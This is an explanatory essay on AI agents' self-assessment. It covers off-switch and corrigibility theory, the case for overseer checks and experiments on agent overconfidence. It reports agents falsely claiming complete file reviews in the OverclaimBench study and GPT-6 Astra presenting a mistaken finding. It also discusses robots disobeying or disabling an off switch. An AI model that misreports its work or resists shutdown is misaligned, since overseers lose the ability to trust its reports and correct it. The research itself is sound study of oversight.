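If an agent cannot certify itself, it may do better to let somebody else check. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would have a reason to do so. Their model has a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure how much a certain action is worth to them. It has three options:

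- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first assume that the human always chooses correctly and that asking has no downside. Waiting is then never worse than the other two options. It is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being harmful, because the human will allow a good action and stop a harmful one.

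Suppose an action yields +10 with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2. If the system can first ask for a free and reliable check, it avoids the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so asking has an expected value of 8.

Real checks take time and money. If this one lowers the payoff by 4, asking is worth 8 − 4 = 4, still better than acting or doing nothing. But the agent chooses based on its own probability estimate, which may be wrong.

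| Believed chance of success | Computed value of acting | Computed value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −29 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 80% (true) | −2 | 4 | Ask |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | Ask |
| 95% | 7 | 5.5 | Act |

An agent that believes p is 95% computes 7 for acting and 5.5 for asking, so it skips the check. In fact it gets −2 on average, when asking would have given it 4. The check is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents, 50(1 − p), is more than the 4 it subtracts from the payoff, which means when p is below 92%. An agent that believes p is 90% is also overconfident, but this does no harm because it still asks. Once its belief passes 92%, its overconfidence leads it to judge both that the action is safe and that the check isn't worthwhile.

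The 35% row shows the opposite mistake. This agent neither acts nor asks, and gives up an average gain of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents "will be difficult to correct" and underconfident ones will be ineffective. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from.

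### Fallible humans and faulty models

The result also depends on the person doing the checking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. If a person's decisions are unrelated to whether the action is good, waiting for them is never better than the best of the other options. This includes a reviewer who approves everything, since the review only delays the action.

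Most reviewers fall somewhere in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, this person allows the +10 outcome about 73% of the time and the −50 outcome less than 1% of the time. Even if asking is free, an agent that believes its chance of success is 95% computes 6.93 for asking and 7 for acting, so it acts. At the true chance of 80%, asking this imperfect person is worth about 5.8 and acting is still worth −2.

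They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the best alternative, is

σ² × T − |μ| × C.

T measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's true value, and C is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and the second is the loss the overrides would cause if they came at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² and the benefit shrink towards zero. If the person still sometimes overrides the robot by mistake, the loss remains, and a confident enough robot stops deferring.

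Disobeying may be the right choice if the robot's confidence is justified. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with a perfect model of human preferences can always do better than one that blindly obeys, and it recommends that in the long term robots decide intelligently when to obey. But the robot makes this decision with its own model, and the paper finds that it obeys too little when that model lacks something the person cares about. For example, an agent clearing disk space may know about storage costs but not about a legal duty to keep certain files. If its user refuses to let it delete them, the agent may attribute the refusal to human error.

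The same paper finds that adding irrelevant features to a robot's model of a person's preferences makes the robot more obedient, and that it still produces more value than a blindly obedient one. So it is safer to err towards a more complex model. The paper also proposes using the person's first order to check the model. A robot that estimates preferences by finding those that best fit a person's orders should nearly always obey the first one. If it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it can respond by becoming more obedient.

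This helps only with errors that leave signs the agent can recognise. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove a system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values by observing them. Its incentive to obey a command depends on whether it can learn from the command which actions are valuable. In the worked example, an agent that gives the −50 outcome zero probability would learn nothing from a refusal, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. It would compute a value of 10 for acting and 6 for asking.

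Carey suggests looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. Checking that module is easier than checking everything the system believes about human values, though Carey finds difficulties with the simple ways of building such a system.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable its off switch, learn what it can from them and then decide for itself.

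### The evidence gap

Under the off-switch argument, an agent has a reason to accept a check only while it is uncertain. But an overseer can have good reason to insist on a check even when the agent is certain and correct, because the overseer lacks the agent's evidence.

Suppose the payoffs are the same and 100 agents each report a 99% chance of success. Eighty are right. The other 20 are sincere but mistaken, and each has a true chance of 40%. The overseer cannot tell which are which.

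| | 80 accurate agents | 20 mistaken agents | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 9.4 | −26 | 2.3 |
| Check first | 5.9 | 0 | 4.7 |

The overseer should check all of them, even though each check on an accurate agent wastes 3.5 on average. Letting agents act alone would be better only if fewer than about 12% of them were mistaken.

An accurate agent could correctly object that the check is pointless in its case. But the mistaken agents would make the same objection just as confidently, so exempting confident agents would exempt all 100. An accurate agent that wants the overseer's policy to work therefore has a reason to accept the check, and that reason does not weaken as the agent becomes more confident.

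It does require the agent to weigh the policy as well as each action. An agent that only maximises value on each occasion would compute 9.4 for acting and 5.9 for asking, and would act. A designer who wants it to ask must give oversight a priority that does not depend on this calculation.

Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, sets a priority of this kind. Claude is meant to be broadly safe first, so that humans can oversee AI during the current phase of development, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and any other training or instruction is supposed to be consistent with it. The evidence gap is a good argument for this priority because it applies even if Claude's judgement is sound. Training may not produce the intended priority, however, and Anthropic says it will be open about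 where Claude's behaviour departs from what it intended, for example in its published system cards.

The overseer can narrow the gap with evidence that a mistaken agent could not easily produce. Suppose the overseer lets each of the 100 agents try five similar tasks in a setting where failure does no harm. An accurate agent succeeds at all five about 95% of the time, and a mistaken one about 1% of the time. Fewer than 1 in 300 of the agents with perfect records would be mistaken, so the overseer could reasonably stop checking them on tasks of that kind. This assumes the agents behave the same way when the consequences are real.

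### When self-assessment is the doubter

Besides being too sure of itself, an agent may doubt a correct conclusion, and its designer then has to decide whether the doubt should override the conclusion. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that it often should not, even if the agent's self-assessment is generally reliable. Epistemic akrasia, the term behind the title, means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

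In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but identifies no error. The agent accepts the warning when assessing itself, but keeps its conclusion.

The obvious remedy is a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli tests it on 1,000 invented cases in which the evaluator has given a warning. The agent's reasoning is unsound in 900 of them and sound in 100. Keeping a sound conclusion scores +1, keeping an unsound one scores −1 and dropping either scores 0. If the agent cannot tell correct warnings from mistaken ones, it should drop everything, since keeping everything would score −800.

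But suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep can use an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. The process keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, for a score of 50. The self-assessment cannot use this signal and relies on a different clue. The cases then divide as follows.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the conclusion, self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
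| Agent keeps the conclusion, self-assessment objects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops the conclusion, self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Agent drops the conclusion, self-assessment objects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion despite a negative self-assessment, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would therefore lower the score from 50 to 37. The signal has already removed most of the unsound conclusions, so the remaining negative assessments fall disproportionately on sound ones.

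A self-assessment that rejected every conclusion would be right 900 times, only 20 fewer than the 920 reported here. But Agolli's point does not depend on that figure. An overall accuracy rate is weak evidence of accuracy in the cases where a judgement changes what happens, so an auditor would need to measure accuracy in those cases separately.

A conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment does not alone show which is wrong. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, even though that ledger reuses identifiers. The self-assessment correctly flags the conclusion, so in this case the agent should withdraw it. Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree would not reliably fix either case, since the training could produce a self-assessment that approves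 whatever conclusions the agent keeps.

Agolli proposes using an objection as a reason to investigate. Suppose reporting a conclusion is scored the same way as keeping it, and each reliable check subtracts 0.2 points. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 13, while checking them first would score 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that the self-assessment approves, checking would lower the score from 37 to 30.2. The self-assessment is therefore good for deciding which conclusions to check, even though it is poor for deciding which to drop.

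Nobody has shown that a real AI system is built like the one in the example. Agolli cites an experiment in which a classifier that read a model's internal states detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own assessment. This suggests that a model can contain information about its errors that it does not report. But the experiment only measured whether answers were correct. It did not test whether the reasoning was sound or whether the model used the information to resist a misleading warning.

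Agolli also separates keeping a conclusion from acting on it, and allows that a doubt too weak to overturn a belief may be strong enough to delay an irreversible action. The disputed conclusions in the example are sound about 56% of the time, so they are worth keeping under Agolli's scoring. But with the payoffs used for the off-switch game, an agent with a 56% chance of success should ask before acting.

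## Experiments: asking agents for their chance of success

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. Predicting success is harder for agents, because their success depends on many edits, searches and commands they have not yet carried out.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began with single-step tasks. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving, in one attempt, each of 1,140 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks. The instructions warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. Separately, the models attempted the same problems.

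Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did somewhat better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve, as measured by AUROC. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were not consistently better on either measure. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in ability and AUROC appeared to rise, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

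The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could have used it to solve a short problem before giving its forecast. The results therefore describe snap judgements, and an agent that can think before it answers might do better.

### Learning from losses

Barkan and colleagues then added financial stakes. They offered a model nine jobs in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench problem. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. The model could see its earlier offers and results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

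Half of the offers were solvable. The researchers collected 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and used them to fill all 512 possible sequences of nine offers, each solvable or unsolvable. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model remained somewhat overconfident, with average forecasts of success above 50% even though half of the problems were unsolvable.

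Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at recognising hard problems. It made money by declining more of the offers it rated lowest. Suppose a model accepts 96% of solvable problems and 90% of unsolvable ones. It earns 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.90, or 3 cents per offer. If it ranks problems the same way but requires a higher rating before accepting, so that it accepts 70% of the solvable ones and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 17.5 cents. Declining offers at random would not have helped, because it would have turned down good and bad offers equally often.

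### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the formula for when to act gives a threshold of 50%. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% should therefore accept, but if its true chance is 30%, it will lose an average of 40 cents for every dollar at stake.

Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models decided this way. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had made so far, then found the confidence threshold in each group that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. Nearly all decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

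The thresholds also show how a model weighs losses against gains. By the same formula, a model with a 70% threshold treats a lost dollar as about 2.3 times as important as a gained one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which offset part of their overconfidence. Risk aversion also explains how a small drop in confidence could lead to many more refusals. If most forecasts are near 75% and the threshold is 70%, a fall of ten points would reverse most decisions.

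"Rational" is a slightly generous description, because the models gave their estimate and decision in the same line, which makes consistency easy, and the researchers chose each threshold to fit the decisions. A high threshold could also reflect a model's discounting of its own estimates rather than loss aversion. Still, the result suggests that better decision rules would not help these models much unless their estimates also improved. A confidence gate that used the estimates without adjustment would make the same mistakes as the models.

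### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls on each bug. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its work. The researchers tested ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 tasks.

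The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the agent became familiar with the bug, but for most configurations they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. These models quickly became confident about the bugs they would go on to fix, but their confidence about the others slowly rose and narrowed the gap. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they reflected on their finished work. Configurations that used hidden reasoning did no better than those without it.

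The researchers told the agents they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on whether they fixed the bug. Nothing in the experiment rewarded a high estimate, so it can't have created the incentive that Lovén and colleagues describe. Earlier training may still have taught the models to sound confident.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared estimates made before, during and after each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files. One copy of a model wrote the fix and another estimated the chance that it would work. No agent was strictly rating itself, but the researchers could control exactly what the estimator saw. Before the task, the estimator could read the code but not run anything. During the task, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it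 saw the finished change, or patch.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

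Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The drop was not a useful warning of failure, because average confidence in successful runs stayed within about five points of that in failed runs throughout. Claude's estimates fell more in the runs that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38 in those that failed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

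Claude's average estimate was 10 percentage points below its actual success rate at the 75% mark, but 34 points above it after the patch was finished. An overseer who stopped every run with an estimate below 50% could therefore get nearly opposite results depending on when they asked.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the reviewer to find problems with the patch before estimating whether it worked. One patch was meant to make a book identifier appear in search results on the website Open Library, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

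Across all tasks, this prompt lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

The reviewer's calibration could have improved without it finding more bugs, because all three models were overconfident and anything that lowered their estimates would have helped. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for broken ones, so the prompt lowered its estimates without making it better at telling the two apart. The researchers reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01, by rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with a curve fitted to actual outcomes, a method called Platt scaling.

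But the rescaled estimates don't help much in choosing which patches to trust. GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so its estimates, once well calibrated, have to stay fairly close to 35% for most patches, much like Model A's constant 40%.

The bug-finding prompt may have helped the other two models tell broken patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on broken patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant for either model, and the AUROC figures are also uncertain. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

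| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, bug-finding review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models distinguished successes from failures better before the task than in an ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an estimator gave a 45% chance before the task because it doubted that the agent would know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the intervals overlap heavily, and because the three models worked on the same 100 tasks,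 their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

Asking several models did not solve the problem. Before the task, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A preference for their own work does not fully explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

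### How good could a forecast be?

Even an excellent forecaster could not get an AUROC of 1 in these experiments, because an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each agent configuration five times on the same scientific tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some runs but not others.

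Suppose half of an agent's tasks have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. A forecaster who knew each task's chance and stated it would be perfectly calibrated. But if the agent attempted each task once, the forecaster's AUROC would be only 0.80. An AUROC of 0.6 is poor compared with 0.80, but less poor than it seems compared with a perfect score of 1.

AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. Telling a trivial task from an impossible one is easier than ranking a hundred bugs of similar difficulty, so a higher AUROC on a different benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at predicting its own success.

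### Early doubts and final answers

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much better discrimination, but only at the end of a task. They studied agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, made eight attempts at each of 646 questions and stated their confidence at every step.

Once an agent had its final answer, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The average was no higher than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at the 90% mark. The researchers also tried other signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and combinations of several signals, but no combination beat stated confidence.

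They think this happens mainly because research agents keep changing direction. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. The 55% estimate was based on a line of search that the agent was about to abandon, and its confidence rose to 95% when it found the page on Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer.

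On BrowseComp, the web-browsing benchmark this example comes from, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence correlated little with the final result before the last switch and became steadily more informative after it. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, confidence at the end was on average 15 points higher in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones.

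The agents were still badly overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% at the halfway point, against a success rate of 31%, and 65% at the end. Requiring 90% confidence in the final answer would have caught about 76% of the failures. But because about 62% of all runs failed, roughly a third of the answers that met this threshold would still have been wrong. With an 80% threshold, nearly half would have been wrong.

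Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using the agent's confidence. In one, the agent paused to reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the work. In the other, it finished, then started again if its final confidence was below 90%. Starting again gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, on both models and all three sets of questions they tested. This works well for research because a wasted search does little harm, but it would be a bad plan for an agent that might delete a database before it finishes.

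Early estimates seem to be more informative when actions have lasting effects. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues argue that an agent that has changed files can't switch direction as easily, and they found fewer switches on these tasks.

These figures are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, who also used programming tasks. This may be because the TerminalBench agents ran commands and saw the output, while the reviewers in Kaddour's experiment could only read. The tasks in that experiment may also have been harder to tell apart.

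### Tools and misplaced trust

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested how different tools affect the confidence of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They gave it web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions the model got wrong in every condition, where lower confidence is always better.

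| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool, no extra training | Tool, with training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search: HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code: MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns something that looks relevant, whereas a program can crash or give an answer that contradicts the model's reasoning.

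That may be right, but the experiment changed the subject as well as the tool, so some of the difference could come from the difference between factual questions and mathematics. The benefit of code was also modest. In the best coding set-up, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still nearly 90%.

Agents can also trust a tool too much when deciding whether to use it. In one task, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions and access to AstroSage-8B, a model specialised in the subject. The general-purpose models that ran the agents could answer about 97% of the questions correctly by themselves, while AstroSage could answer only 67%. The agents should have ignored it, but they used it in 99.8% of 2,160 runs and scored 68.5% on average.

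The agents did this even when the instructions did not mention AstroSage and they had to find it among the available files. On a similar medical task, every agent used a weaker specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents may assume a specialist must be better, or may never think to test their own answers. The set-up probably also encouraged them, since it described the agent as a researcher and gave it a collection of specialist models.

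This error differs from overconfidence, because the agents relied too readily on a tool and made too little use of an ability they already had. But when Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to predict their scores on tasks where the specialist really was better, the predictions were too high on average. They were more accurate when the agent had full instructions for the task, and Claude Sonnet 5 predicted its scores more accurately than the largest Qwen model did.

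### Comparison with people

People are also often overconfident. In 2025, Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to answer trivia questions and interpret hand-drawn pictures, and to give their confidence before and after answering. Barkan and colleagues report that the chatbots' confidence judgements were typically at least as accurate as people's, and that the chatbots' AUROCs were similar to those in the coding experiments. Many of the chatbots were more overconfident after answering than before.

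Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their own tasks, so their experiments don't show whether a programmer would have predicted success on the same bugs any better. The average person may also be too easy a standard, since some people are very well calibrated and an organisation would presumably want one of them to approve dangerous actions.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested are only slightly newer. Xuan and colleagues' comparison of search and code used only one small model, which was already old when they published their results.

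*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including some from the GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5 families. The models controlled a simulated person in a house. Tasks ranged from a single action, such as waving, to a sequence, such as finding a mop, cleaning a stain and then sitting down. In about half of the runs, the simulator secretly made something go wrong, such as making the agent drop an object or leaving a door closed after the agent tried to open it.

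Before each task, the model listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list would be exactly right. It updated the list as it worked and reviewed the result at the end.

| Model | ECE before the task | ECE after rescaling | AUROC before the task | ECE at final review | AUROC at final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
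| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

All eight models were generally overconfident, although GPT-6.1 Terra's estimates before the task were much better calibrated than the others'. Every model also distinguished its good forecasts from its bad ones fairly well. Rescaling is more useful here than it was for GPT-5.2-Codex, because the rescaled estimates are roughly calibrated and still vary enough to sort tasks. Yang and colleagues fitted the rescaling on some tasks and tested it on others, so the calibration is not just a result of overfitting. The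 tasks' wide range of difficulty probably made the AUROCs higher than they would be on a set of similar tasks.

The models were worst at noticing when something had gone wrong. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. In one run, the agent dropped a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. It saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger had not changed.

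Mistakes like this also affected the forecasts. When an agent kept its forecast after wrongly reporting progress, its confidence in that forecast rose on average. When it changed its forecast after such a report, it expected to complete about 31 percentage points more of the task, while its forecast accuracy fell by 27 points. This is worrying because an agent that has misread its situation may then be more willing to continue.

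### Models that underrate themselves

There is also some evidence that recent models underrate themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked models which model they were and how capable they were, measuring capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The models could generally identify whether they belonged to the Claude or ChatGPT family, but not their version or whether they were one of the family's smaller or larger models. Recent models underestimated their capability, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a similar score to Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model.

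Variengien then let the models use the web and write code to test themselves, but the models barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they worked out how recent their training data was and inferred that they must be newer models. Variengien suggests that models learn what AI can do mainly from text about older systems, and retain little about the hard tasks they solved in training. This would explain why a new model describes itself as if it were an old one.

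Variengien calls these quick experimental results, and they concern general ability, not the chance of success on a particular task. A model could easily underestimate its overall ability because it is thinking of older models, yet overestimate its chance of fixing a specific bug because the fix looks straightforward and it overlooks what could go wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5 was in both experiments, and it was overconfident in the simulated house.

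A few of the task-level results also suggest underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic late in its coding runs. In the household tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro were often right when they reported that an action had changed nothing, but they were too unsure of those reports. Overconfidence was still the usual error on specific tasks in the late-2026 models that Yang and colleagues tested, so none of this shows that the general direction of error has reversed.

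Agents' overconfidence could turn into underconfidence without any improvement in self-knowledge. Models are succeeding at more tasks, so their estimates could become too low without changing. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success for its finished patches, but only 35% of them worked. If a later model's average estimate were still 73% but 90% of its patches worked, it would be underconfident by 17 points, even if it were no better at predicting which patches would fail.

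An overseer who had learned to subtract 38 points from the old model's estimates would read the new model's 73% as 35% and stop a lot of good work. Any correction for overconfidence therefore needs fresh results whenever the model or the kind of task changes.

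## Experiments: how agents report and grade their own finished work

Agents usually finish a task with a written report rather than a probability. The report can mislead because the agent wrongly believes its work is right, because it describes work the agent never did, or because the agent prefers its own work to better work by somebody else. These errors need different remedies. Better tests might correct a mistaken belief, but they wouldn't stop an agent from claiming to have read files it never opened.

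*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra believed a false conclusion it had drawn from its own experiment. Epoch AI had given the model tasks from its staff's work, one of which included a pilot experiment on the abilities of other models. Astra set the limit on those models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The failures really happened, so a reviewer comparing Astra's conclusion with its logs would have found the mistake only by realising that the output limit had caused them.

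### Claims about work that was not done

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure false reports, and describe it in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). An agent reviews a collection of files in which the researchers had planted defects, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
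| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4, including stored payment-card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4, including a batch command that authorises only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

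Eight proprietary models worked in their makers' own command-line software, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for the three tasks involving code that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every task was feasible. No tools were broken, and even the largest collection filled only 76% of the proprietary models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

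The researchers checked each report against the agent's own transcript. A program counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools contained at least one line found in no other file of the collection, even if the line came up in a search. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review.

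In 67.9% of runs, agents left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of these 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, a total of 80.4% after rounding.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
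|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
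| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

A claim of a complete review was therefore weak evidence of one. Even if all 366 agents that touched every file had claimed a complete review, only 366 of 775 such claims, or 47%, would have been true. Touching every file is also a weak test of a complete review, since 17.8% of the runs that did so read less than half of the lines.

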